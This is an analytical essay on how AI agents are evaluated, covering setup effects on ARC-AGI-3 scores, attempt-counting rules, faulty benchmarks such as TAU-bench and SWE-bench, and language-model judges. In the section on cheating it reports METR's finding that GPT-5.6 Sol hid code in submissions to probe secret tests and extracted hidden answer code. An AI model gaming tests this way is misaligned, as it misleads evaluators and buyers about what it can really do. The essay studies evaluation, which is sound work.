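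The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published conditions for independent testing. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects to the members' ties to the AI industry through donors and through staff who move between the two. The follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), argues that the forum's conditions cannot deal with evaluators' hope of future access. It gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who writes a favourable report partly for fear of not being invited back. Such an incentive doesn't prove that anyone has softened a finding, but a reader of the report cannot tell whether the evaluator did.

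Testing through an ordinary customer account avoids that dependence, but under terms like Salesforce's it breaks the contract.

### Disagreement over what an agent is

Comparing AI agents requires agreement on what counts as one, and rival definitions make that hard to reach. After a Brookings workshop on this question, Tabassi and colleagues recommended treating agency as a matter of degree and describing each system by how independently it acts, how much it learns and how far it pursues goals. They also warned that rules that define agents by today's technology could soon be out of date.

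Sellers have taken advantage of the confusion through "agent washing", which means relabelling older software, such as a chatbot or a fixed office automation, as an agent. Gartner, an analyst firm, estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents were "real", according to CIO Dive. That number can be hard to use because it depends on how Gartner decided which companies were real, which CIO Dive doesn't explain.

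Under the test in HFS Research's *Stop falling for ‘agentic-washing’ and demand proof before purchase* (2025), a product deserves the label "agentic" only if it can break a goal into steps, choose tools across different systems, remember context and recover from failure. HFS considers UiPath's Autopilot and Automation Anywhere's Co-Pilot, for example, to be useful aids for building automations rather than independent agents.

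Many of the agents that businesses rely on might not qualify under HFS's definition. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or on trial, and 16 had set the sequence of steps in advance, rather than letting the agent plan its own, to keep it reliable. In a separate survey, 68% of the deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. A buyer who insisted on HFS's definition could end up with a more autonomous product that did the job worse.

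An evaluator can avoid most of this argument by defining its categories by the job. For example, it can give a planning agent, a fixed workflow and a relabelled chatbot the same airline reservation to cancel, and report which ones do it correctly, whatever their vendors call them. Agent washing is therefore more a reason to want ratings than an obstacle to them. Tim Sanders, who leads research at the software-review site G2, told CIO Dive that he was "having a really hard time relying on vendor-supplied reliability statistics".

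### Buyers who want results on their own work

The most serious doubt is whether buyers would learn what they need to know from a public rating. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams, 15 of which evaluated their agents without a benchmark. Those 15 relied on user feedback, monitoring the agent at work and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results.

The other five built their own benchmarks. One wrote its tasks from scratch with experts, and four assembled theirs from material such as logs and support tickets. None of these could easily serve another company. A team that makes voice agents told the researchers that a standard test was not feasible because each client had its own tools and local style of conversation.

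Outside programming, answers are often hard to check too. A team whose agent prepares insurance approvals learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. In the survey, 74% of those who described their methods relied on people to check the agent's work, though only 31 respondents answered that question.

These findings are limited evidence about buyers, because the teams build agents and many came from the researchers' professional networks. Some of the 75% might also have used a good public test if one had existed, since Pan and colleagues attribute the figure partly to a shortage of suitable benchmarks.

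Some in the industry think in-house testing is better than third-party evaluation. Wang (2026), in *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals*, calls it "the new competitive differentiator". There is a good case for this view, since a company knows its customers, rules and records, and can decide which mistakes it can tolerate. Its private tasks are also less likely to end up in a model's training data. Tabassi and colleagues add that tailoring a test to a particular use requires help from experts in that field, and a company may already employ them.

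An in-house test works well for a builder that needs to know whether today's version of its product is better than yesterday's, but a buyer needs to choose among products from several builders, each of which has its own test and a reason to report favourable results.

Large buyers can run their own trials. HFS Research advises them to define "agent" in the contract, demand records of everything the agent does, and tie payments to results. A dentist's office or a family looking for a shopping agent has to accept the seller's standard terms, and doesn't have the months that some teams in Pan and colleagues' study spent collecting and labelling test data. Even a bank with a testing department can't properly test 30 products, so it would also benefit from a public rating that narrowed the choice to three.

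The disagreement is therefore about whether rankings carry over from one workplace to another. A washing machine that cleans well in a laboratory usually cleans well at home, even though the laundry is different. A public rating of agents is similarly useful if the agent that best handles an invented airline's customers also tends to do best at a real hotel, but it is of little use for this kind of work if the order changes with every employer. Tabassi and colleagues list the link between test results and real performance as a question that still needs research. Until someone answers it, an evaluator would be safer starting with jobs that differ little from one customer to the next, such as buying a television.

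### Why car crash tests found a sponsor

Car safety ratings faced a similar problem of who would pay, which the US government and car insurers solved. The government has published crash-test ratings since the late 1970s. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit that car insurers fund, buys cars, crashes them and publishes the results for free. Insurers don't sell cars, and they don't need to charge readers because they save money on injury claims when drivers choose safer cars and makers respond by building them.

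Crash tests are also easier to keep up to date, because a car's basic structure usually stays the same for several years and one test can inform buyers for much of that time. A carmaker that dislikes its rating can't take back the tested car. Dummies record the forces on the body in the same way in every car, and researchers can compare the ratings with deaths and injuries on real roads.

Nobody bears enough of the losses from AI agents' failures to have a strong reason to fund independent testing. Sellers limit what they owe when an agent fails. Anysphere caps its liability at the greater of $100 and the customer's last six months of fees, and Cognition makes customers responsible for checking whether the agent's output is suitable. Most of the losses fall on customers, and each customer's share is usually too small to justify paying for a national testing programme. An insurer that covered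 agents' mistakes for thousands of businesses would have much more reason to pay for one.

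## Why do two scores for the same system disagree?

Without a common evaluator, everyone who tests an AI agent chooses their own settings, so two honest testers, or even one, can publish very different scores for the same model. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in November 2026, the model scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's software and 70.3% with the standard setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

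ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing it. Its score depends partly on how many actions it takes compared with how many were taken by members of the public who played the same games.

### What the agent can remember

ARC Prize published a more detailed comparison for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, whose best score was 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). ARC Prize calls these setups "harnesses", but they differ in how they manage the model's memory, which the scaffold handles.

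OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8%. The model writes private reasoning before each move, which the standard setup then discarded after the move, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest messages.

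OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. The first carries the model's reasoning over from one move to the next. The second, called compaction, summarises a conversation that gets too long instead of deleting its start. On the benchmark's public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an interest in this result. Its setup also differed by capping the record at 175,000 tokens instead of characters, though OpenAI says the two limits are nearly the same for these games. But ARC Prize's own test of GPT-6 Astra, with the same kind of settings, found a gain of 37 points, so the evidence for the effect doesn't come only from OpenAI.

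People who quote these scores often leave out the setup. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", in a sentence that doesn't mention the setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's own software. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in the same column.

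Going by those two scores, GPT-6 Astra improved on the older model by 92 points. With the standard setup for both models, it improved by 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large gain. The other 37 points, two-fifths of the apparent gain, came from changing the setup.

The setup can also decide which model comes first:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
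| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard scores for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon come from Faisal. ARC Prize lists Fable's 97.7% without naming the setup, but it is so far above the model's standard score that it almost certainly comes from the adapted setup.

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard setup and trails it by about two with the adapted one. All the adapted scores are so close to 100% that they barely separate the models. The standard setup spreads the same four models over 31 points, but it does so by removing memory that these companies' customers can normally use.

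### Reasoning effort and spending

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each setup, and so produced twelve scores for one model on one set of games. The costs here are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup | Cost, standard setup | Cost, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
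| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points in the standard setup, but by about three in the adapted one. This is probably because a model that can't see its earlier reasoning has to redo it before every move, so it scores much worse when it can't reason for long. A tester who studied reasoning effort in only one setup would misjudge its effect in the other.

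The two best scores also come from different effort settings, 62.7% from "max" and 99.9% from "high". When both setups use "high", the gap is wider, with scores of 54.8% and 99.9%.

ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so small differences in the table, such as the one between 98.4% and 99.9%, are hard to interpret. In the standard setup, the model did better with no reasoning than with "low" reasoning. That may be a real effect, or the "low" run may have been unlucky.

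Higher spending didn't bring higher scores in these runs. The most expensive run cost about $50,000 and scored 35.2%, while the cheapest cost about $17,000 and scored 98.6%. An agent that doesn't understand a game can spend a lot of money on useless moves.

In other tests, a bigger budget does help. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model on an older benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles require only an answer, not a series of actions. The model scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Both scores are correct, but a buyer who saw only the second would not know how much computing it took.

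A spending limit also needs a rule for what happens when a system exceeds it or fails to finish. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts unfinished tasks as wrong and shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. The foundation's testing policy also caps each run on its semi-private games, which it withholds from the public, at $10,000. All twelve GPT-6 Astra runs exceeded that limit by at least $7,000. The extra spending doesn't invalidate the scores, but it makes them less comparable with those of any model that had to stay within the limit.

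### When the agent cheats

Testers also have to decide how to count a task that an agent passes by cheating. This choice greatly changed one of METR's estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time.

In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

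METR calculated three different time horizons from the same model behaviour, depending on how it treated cheating. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours, and discarding the attempts in which the model cheated gives 71 hours.

The estimates vary so much because METR has few very long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR models how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer and estimates the length at which it reaches 50%. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, whether honestly or not, its success rate stays above 50% across the range tested, and METR has to extrapolate. Rescoring a few long tasks can then add hundreds of hours to the estimate.

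Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The 95% confidence interval for the resulting estimate runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. Even the 11.3-hour estimate has an interval from 5 to 40 hours. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

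For a buyer, counting cheating as failure makes the most sense, because a program that only appears to work is useless or worse. But this rule can underestimate what a model can do. A model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if the instructions had been clearer, and METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat. The rule also depends on detecting cheating, since any cheated attempt a tester misses still counts as a success.

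Changing the grader can also change a score, though on a smaller scale. When HAL corrected the grading on CORE-Bench Hard by hand, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose by almost 18 points, although the agent's work hadn't changed. Scores from different versions of a grader are therefore no more comparable than scores from different scaffolds.

### One try, any try or every try

The choice between pass@k, which needs one success in k attempts, and pass^k, which needs k, makes more difference as the number of attempts grows. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 70% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. If it gets eight tries and needs to succeed only once, its chance of passing is

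1 − 0.3⁸ ≈ 99.99%

If it has to succeed all eight times, its chance is

0.7⁸ ≈ 6%

A programmer who can check each attempt automatically and discard the failures may care most about the first number. An airline can't cancel a passenger's flight eight times and keep the best result, so it needs something closer to the second.

Sellers do publish the more generous kind of score. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, a test that involves analysing finished programs without their source code. If attempts were independent, an agent with a 70% chance of solving each task on a single attempt would also score 99.2%, because 1 − 0.3⁴ is 0.992. GPT-6 Astra's single-attempt success rate may be much higher than 70%, but we can't tell from the four-attempt score.

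GPT-4o passed about 61% of TAU-bench's retail tasks on average. If it had that chance on every task and each attempt were independent, it would have passed all eight attempts at a task about 2% of the time (0.61⁸). Yao and colleagues estimated 25%. The estimate is higher because tasks vary in difficulty. An agent may pass some tasks nearly every time and fail others nearly every time, so its average is a poor guide to how it will do on any one of them.

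In the most extreme case, an agent always passes 70% of the tasks and always fails the other 30%. It scores 70% however many attempts it gets and however the tester combines them. A buyer would probably prefer this agent to one that has a 70% chance of passing each task, because its failures are predictable and a person can take over those tasks. The two agents can have the same average score, so to tell them apart a tester has to run each task several times and publish the results for each one.

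### Which tasks, and how many

Many benchmarks have more than one set of tasks, and a model can do better on one set than another. ARC-AGI-3 has public games, which anyone can play, and semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses for official scores. The public games are harder, so ARC Prize expects models to score higher on the semi-private ones. When it checks outside submissions, it accepts a gap of up to 15 points between the two sets. On the two older benchmarks, where the sets differ in other ways, it accepts gaps of up to ten and three points.

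GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games (13.3%) than on the semi-private ones (7.8%), the opposite of what ARC Prize expects. This might be because developers can train their models on public games, but the difference is also small enough to be chance. Either way, someone who compared OpenAI's 38.3% with the official 7.8% would conclude that two settings had made the model's score about five times as high, when on the same games they made it about three times as high.

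The number of tasks matters as well. HAL's leaderboard for the original TAU-bench airline tasks has scores of 56%, 56% and 54% in its top three rows. With 50 tasks, those scores mean 28, 28 and 27 successes. The usual formula for the margin of error on a score p from n tasks, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 56% on 50 tasks, this gives

1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44/50) ≈ 0.14

The margin is therefore about 14 percentage points either way. An agent that scored 56% might have a true success rate from 42% to 70% on such tasks. The top three agents are tied, so a buyer has no reason to prefer the first to the third.

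The margin on the difference between two such agents is wider, at about 19 points, if their results are unrelated. Reducing it to two points would take around 4,750 tasks. All the agents on the leaderboard face the same tasks, so a tester can narrow the margin by comparing them task by task, but no method can show that an agent with 28 successes is better than one with 27.

Running the same 50 tasks again would reduce the effect of lucky and unlucky attempts, but it wouldn't make the tasks more representative. If the 50 included too many cancellations and too few lost bags, a hundred runs would all have the same bias. Repeated runs also wouldn't fix this benchmark's many faulty tasks.

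### How rarely scores are comparable

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, some of whom later built HAL, identified most of these problems in their 2024 paper *AI Agents That Matter*. They argued that research on agents paid too much attention to accuracy and too little to cost. They tested elaborate coding agents against simple ones, one of which just called the model again, up to five times, whenever its program failed the problem's example tests. The simple agents were about as accurate as the elaborate ones, some of which cost far more.

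This result matters for comparisons because a scaffold can retry a task several times within what looks like one attempt. If one agent retries five times and another tries once, the first may rank higher in a table of "single-attempt" scores only because it spent more. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues proposed reporting cost together with accuracy, as HAL later did. They also found that a lack of standard evaluation methods made published results hard to reproduce.

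The problem remained a year later. On seven of HAL's nine benchmarks, nobody could have used earlier results to rank even four of HAL's models without mixing scaffolds. This count covers only HAL's models and benchmarks, so it may miss fair comparisons among older models, but those wouldn't have helped anyone choosing between HAL's models.

Readers often can't correct for differences in setup either, because papers don't fully describe their setups. In an audit of twelve benchmark papers, those on agents scored 0.38 for disclosure, compared with 0.66 for those on static benchmarks, in which a model only answers questions. The gap makes sense because agent tests have more settings to report, such as tools, a scaffold and a spending limit. But its size is uncertain, because the audit was small and only one person did the scoring.

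ARC Prize started its programme of verified scores partly because two scores for the same system can disagree. It warned that self-reported and third-party scores often differ in their choice of data and prompts, among "many other factors". Its dispute with OpenAI showed that running all the tests itself didn't settle which setup was right.

### When is a tailored setup fair?

ARC Prize argues that the standard setup gives every model the same simple interface, so differences in score come from the models. It adds that a truly general AI should solve these games by deciding for itself what to write down. OpenAI argues that evaluators should test a model with the memory it was trained to use, especially when customers have that memory in ChatGPT and Codex.

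Giving every model the same interface doesn't guarantee equal treatment. According to The Decoder, one dispute was over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features that Anthropic's had. If so, the standard setup put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage unrelated to their ability.

The opposite danger is that developers will build a setup to win a particular test. According to a second-hand account on the website Noqta, ARC Prize tried a setup designed around specific public games. With this setup, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. A score like 97.1% is almost no help in predicting how the model would do on a game the designer had never seen.

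ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet has proposed a sensible way to separate these cases. According to Noqta, he would allow general-purpose settings available to all of a developer's customers, as long as testers report the settings and the cost, but forbid setups "custom-made to solve the benchmark". Retained reasoning and compaction pass this test because OpenAI built them for long conversations of every kind and sells them to anyone.

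Some tailored setups are harder to classify. ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a setup called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find its way, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Comparing the results with the human baseline is unfair, but they would be useful to a company that plans to give its agent the same tools.

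One objection to Chollet's rule is that big developers can afford better memory systems, so a leaderboard that allows such systems will partly measure engineering budgets. This is a good objection if the aim is to study the model alone, but it is much weaker if the aim is to help someone buy an agent, since the customer pays for that engineering and benefits from it. A tester can serve both kinds of reader by publishing both scores, as ARC Prize has done since September 2026, with a commitment to label each one.

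Both scores are useful to a company that builds its own agent on GPT-6 Astra. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% suggests that the model could perform much worse in software that discards its reasoning. OpenAI advises developers to stop using its older interface for this reason.

Someone choosing a finished product needs a test of the whole product. Codex customers get retained reasoning and compaction, but also tools for running code, which ARC Prize leaves out of its official tests by default. Even the 99.9% is therefore a score for GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's memory features, and an evaluator would have to run Codex itself to rate it.

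## Do agent benchmarks measure what they claim to?

Even when two testers agree on every setting, their scores can mislead if the tasks or the grader are faulty. Zhu and colleagues check benchmarks for two properties, task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve each task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task.

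TAU-bench's airline tasks lack task validity. In 19 of the 50 tasks (38%), the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The correct final database is therefore the same as the starting one, so an agent that does nothing passes these tasks without knowing any of the airline's rules. It scores 38%, higher than the 35% Zhu and colleagues report for a GPT-4o agent. The top-scoring agent on HAL, at 56%, passes only nine more tasks than the agent that does nothing.

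KernelBench lacks outcome validity. It tests whether agents can write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The grader runs each kernel on random numbers and compares the output with that of a correct program. But it never varies the size or layout of the tables that hold the numbers, so a kernel that would fail with another size or layout can still pass. Zhu and colleagues re-examined kernels from an earlier study and found that the benchmark overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points.

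Benchmark faults can also make agents look worse than they are. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks that test agents on websites and desktop software. In 16 cases the agent had done the task but the grader rejected it. In another 7 the task was impossible, such as one that asked for the battery level of a simulated computer with no battery. So 23 of the 150 recorded failures (15.3%) were wrong, with a margin of error from about 10% to 22%. They didn't review any passes, so their audit can't show whether the benchmarks understate agents' ability overall.

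### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues published their checklist in July 2025, basing it on their experience of building benchmarks, good practice elsewhere and faults others had reported. Its items include whether the answers are inaccessible to the agent and whether a reference solution proves that each task can be solved.

They collected 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI developers had used since January 2024 or that had won awards at academic conferences, and assessed ten of them that had public code. Each benchmark got a point for every checklist item it satisfied. When the checklist revealed a new fault, they ran experiments to confirm it and measure its effect. Seven benchmarks had faults in task validity and seven in outcome validity. All ten fell short on reporting, and eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design.

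| Benchmark | What agents do | Effect of the faults on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming jobs | An agent can score 100% without doing any |
| TAU-bench (airline) | Customer service | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| CVE-Bench | Attacks on insecure web applications | About 33 points too high |
| KernelBench | Programs for graphics chips | About 31 points too high |
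| WebArena | Tasks on websites | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Tasks in the Chrome browser | 28 points too low for one agent |

CVE-Bench was a separate case study in how to repair a benchmark, not one of the ten. Other researchers have obtained high scores on leading benchmarks without doing the tasks.

The faults' effects range from a few points on WebArena to SWE-Lancer's entire scale, so a count of seven out of ten doesn't mean that most agent scores are badly wrong. Nor is the fact that an agent could get a score without doing the task evidence that any published score was obtained that way. But a buyer who sees only the score can't tell a small fault from one that invalidates it, which makes the poor reporting as serious as the faults.

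### Which faults have been repaired?

Zhu and colleagues, several of whom had helped build CVE-Bench, repaired it. In one type of attack, the agent has to make a database run a command that delays its reply. The grader checked only whether the command appeared in the database's log, so agents got credit for commands that never ran. This raised scores by 32.5 percentage points. The team found another fault because agents succeeded at one type of attack every time, which was suspicious in a hard test. Fixing it lowered success rates by 10%.

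Sierra has corrected many of TAU-bench's tasks. The project's page, *tau2-bench*, lists more than 75 fixes to airline, retail and banking tasks, for problems such as wrong expected actions and impossible requirements. The fixes draw on *SABER*, an analysis by Amazon researchers Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025). But Sierra has kept the original scoring rule for airline tasks, so an agent that does nothing would probably still pass any refusal task that doesn't require it to mention particular facts. A simple remedy would be to require agents to explain every refusal to the customer.

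Website changes since OSWorld's release broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks. A corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, now exists, but when Dong and colleagues reviewed 57 of its recorded failures, they found that 10 had been wrongly marked as failures.

Careful checking before release helps but isn't enough. The makers of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out in a terminal, had people and language models review the tasks and tried to cheat their own graders. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of defects. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found problems in 28 tasks and released a repaired version. In one task, the grader failed any agent that changed a single byte of a database file, although the instructions never mentioned this. Other tasks broke because software packages or web pages they relied on had changed. These repairs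 support the researchers' argument that benchmarks, like other software, need continuous maintenance.

### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of AI coding for about 18 months. It is drawn from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that uses real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of a problem and the code as it stood before a programmer fixed it. The grader then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

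Some of these tests rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI paid software engineers to check 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each. In August 2024, working with SWE-bench's creators, it released the 500 tasks that passed. The new benchmark combined real programming work with automatic grading and human checks, and AI developers soon reported their scores on it at most major launches. The work was fairly light, though, as 196 of the 500 tasks would take an engineer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take over an hour, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*.

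OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. Over the previous six months, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame. It took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of them:

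- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the description didn't mention. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", so an agent that solved the problem but gave its function another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra work. One programmer had fixed three problems at once, and the task described only one of them but tested all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

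The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which its model often failed. It comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no agent could honestly pass those 82, the highest possible honest score would be about 84%. The best models were already within a few points of that, so the benchmark could show little further improvement.

But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the task description never mentioned, but the model's written reasoning included information about it from a later release of the software. That release could have been in its training data, since the project is public and models train on public code.

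OpenAI then looked for more direct signs of memorisation. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only its identification number. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points that added to their scores, so nobody can correct the old scores.

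OpenAI's review concentrated on tests that were too strict, but tests can also be too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review agent-written fixes that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. METR doesn't treat this as a limit on what agents can do, because the agents didn't get comments and a chance to revise their work, as a human programmer normally would. Still, a company that took a score of 60% to mean "resolves 60% of our bugs" would be expecting too much.

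### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, as a replacement. Its tasks are longer, and Scale Labs, the company's research group, found that leading models scoring over 70% on SWE-bench Verified got only about 23% on Pro. Eight months later, the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks was 80.3%.

In May 2026 the startup Datacurve published an audit of Pro's graders, reporting 8% false positives (bad work that passed) and 25% false negatives (good work that failed). VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes this as wrong verdicts on about a third of the attempts reviewed, which is correct only if both percentages are shares of all those attempts.

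Datacurve had a commercial reason to find fault with Pro, because it used the audit to introduce its own rival benchmark, DeepSWE. Mentat's *The benchmark that caught itself*, a short item on a news-summary site, reports that Datacurve also sells coding data to AI developers. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, which Datacurve wrote from scratch so that no solution would be online. The average solution is 668 lines, compared with 120 for Pro. At launch, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 70%, 16 points ahead of the next model, while public leaderboards had shown the leading models close together.

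A wider spread of scores makes a benchmark more useful only if the differences are real. Mentat reports that Datacurve had to withdraw some DeepSWE scores because its testers had accidentally exposed answers to a model. Epoch AI now publishes DeepSWE results, but it takes them from Datacurve's leaderboard, so they aren't an independent check.

The better support for Datacurve's criticism of Pro comes from OpenAI, which had some reason to defend the benchmark because it had recommended it. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of all 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI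 estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Datacurve's audit counted wrong verdicts on attempts, whereas OpenAI's counted faulty tasks, and a faulty task can still produce a correct verdict. The percentages therefore aren't directly comparable, but both audits found too many errors to ignore.

OpenAI's estimate also casts doubt on the top score. If 30% of the tasks were broken and the best model failed only about 20% of all tasks, it must have passed broken tasks making up at least 10% of the benchmark. Lenient tests could explain much of that, since the engineers chose them as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. On the other broken tasks it passed, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it from training. Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied existing solutions,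 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Both benchmarks took their tasks from old open-source work, and this explains many of their faults. Programmers write tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion the agent never sees, and not to accept every possible solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models, as Datacurve did for DeepSWE. Such tasks cost more, and someone has to keep them out of training data.

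### Can a language model do the grading?

A company that uses an agent for customer service usually has no record of what its database should contain after each conversation. Instead, it may ask another language model to read the conversation and decide whether the agent succeeded. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested whether such a judge agrees with a benchmark's grader.

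Im ran two models on 90 airline and retail tasks from TAU²-bench, for a total of 2,160 rollouts, some with extra safety checks. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, judged each rollout from the conversation and the agent's tool calls, without seeing the answer key or the company's policy. When it judged the same rollout twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's grader on only 56.2% of rollouts.

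The judge was consistent mainly because it passed about 96% of all rollouts, including 929 of the 1,007 that the grader failed. A judge that passed rollouts at random at that rate would agree with itself about 92% of the time. Passing every rollout would match the grader's verdict 53.4% of the time, so reading the conversations improved agreement with the grader by less than three points.

Disagreement between the benchmark's grader and the judge doesn't show which is wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 rollouts without seeing either verdict. On whether the agent had handled the request correctly, the grader matched their labels an estimated 81.8% of the time, which means it was wrong nearly one time in five. The judge matched them an estimated 58.4% of the time.

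The judge did worst on the errors that matter most to a customer. In 11 of the labelled rollouts, the agent changed a record when the policy didn't allow it, for example by cancelling a reservation that didn't qualify. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy, probably because the conversations ended politely and the customer seemed to get what they wanted.

A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, still passed 6 of the 11. When Im gave it the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 rollouts that the human reviewers considered fully correct. A simple rule with no language model also caught all 11. It checks whether the task should change the database and whether a change happened. But it can't distinguish a correct change from an incorrect one, and someone has to specify in advance which requests should lead to a change.

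These results come from one benchmark and older agents, and the two reviewers worked for the same organisation. The reviewers agreed on whether an agent had followed the policy in only 65% of cases at first, and in 74% after they clarified the criteria. None of the automatic methods did better on that question than always answering "yes".

Judges do better with narrower questions. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday office tasks, splits each judgement into short true-or-false statements. Its judge agreed with human reviewers on 89.9% of a sample of these statements. That is much better than 58.4%, but it applies to single statements rather than whole tasks. If a task has five statements and the judge's errors are independent, the judge would agree with reviewers on all five only about 59% of the time. The judge was less reliable when it reported a safety problem, since reviewers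 confirmed only 10 of 17 such verdicts.

### Can a flawed benchmark still rank agents correctly?

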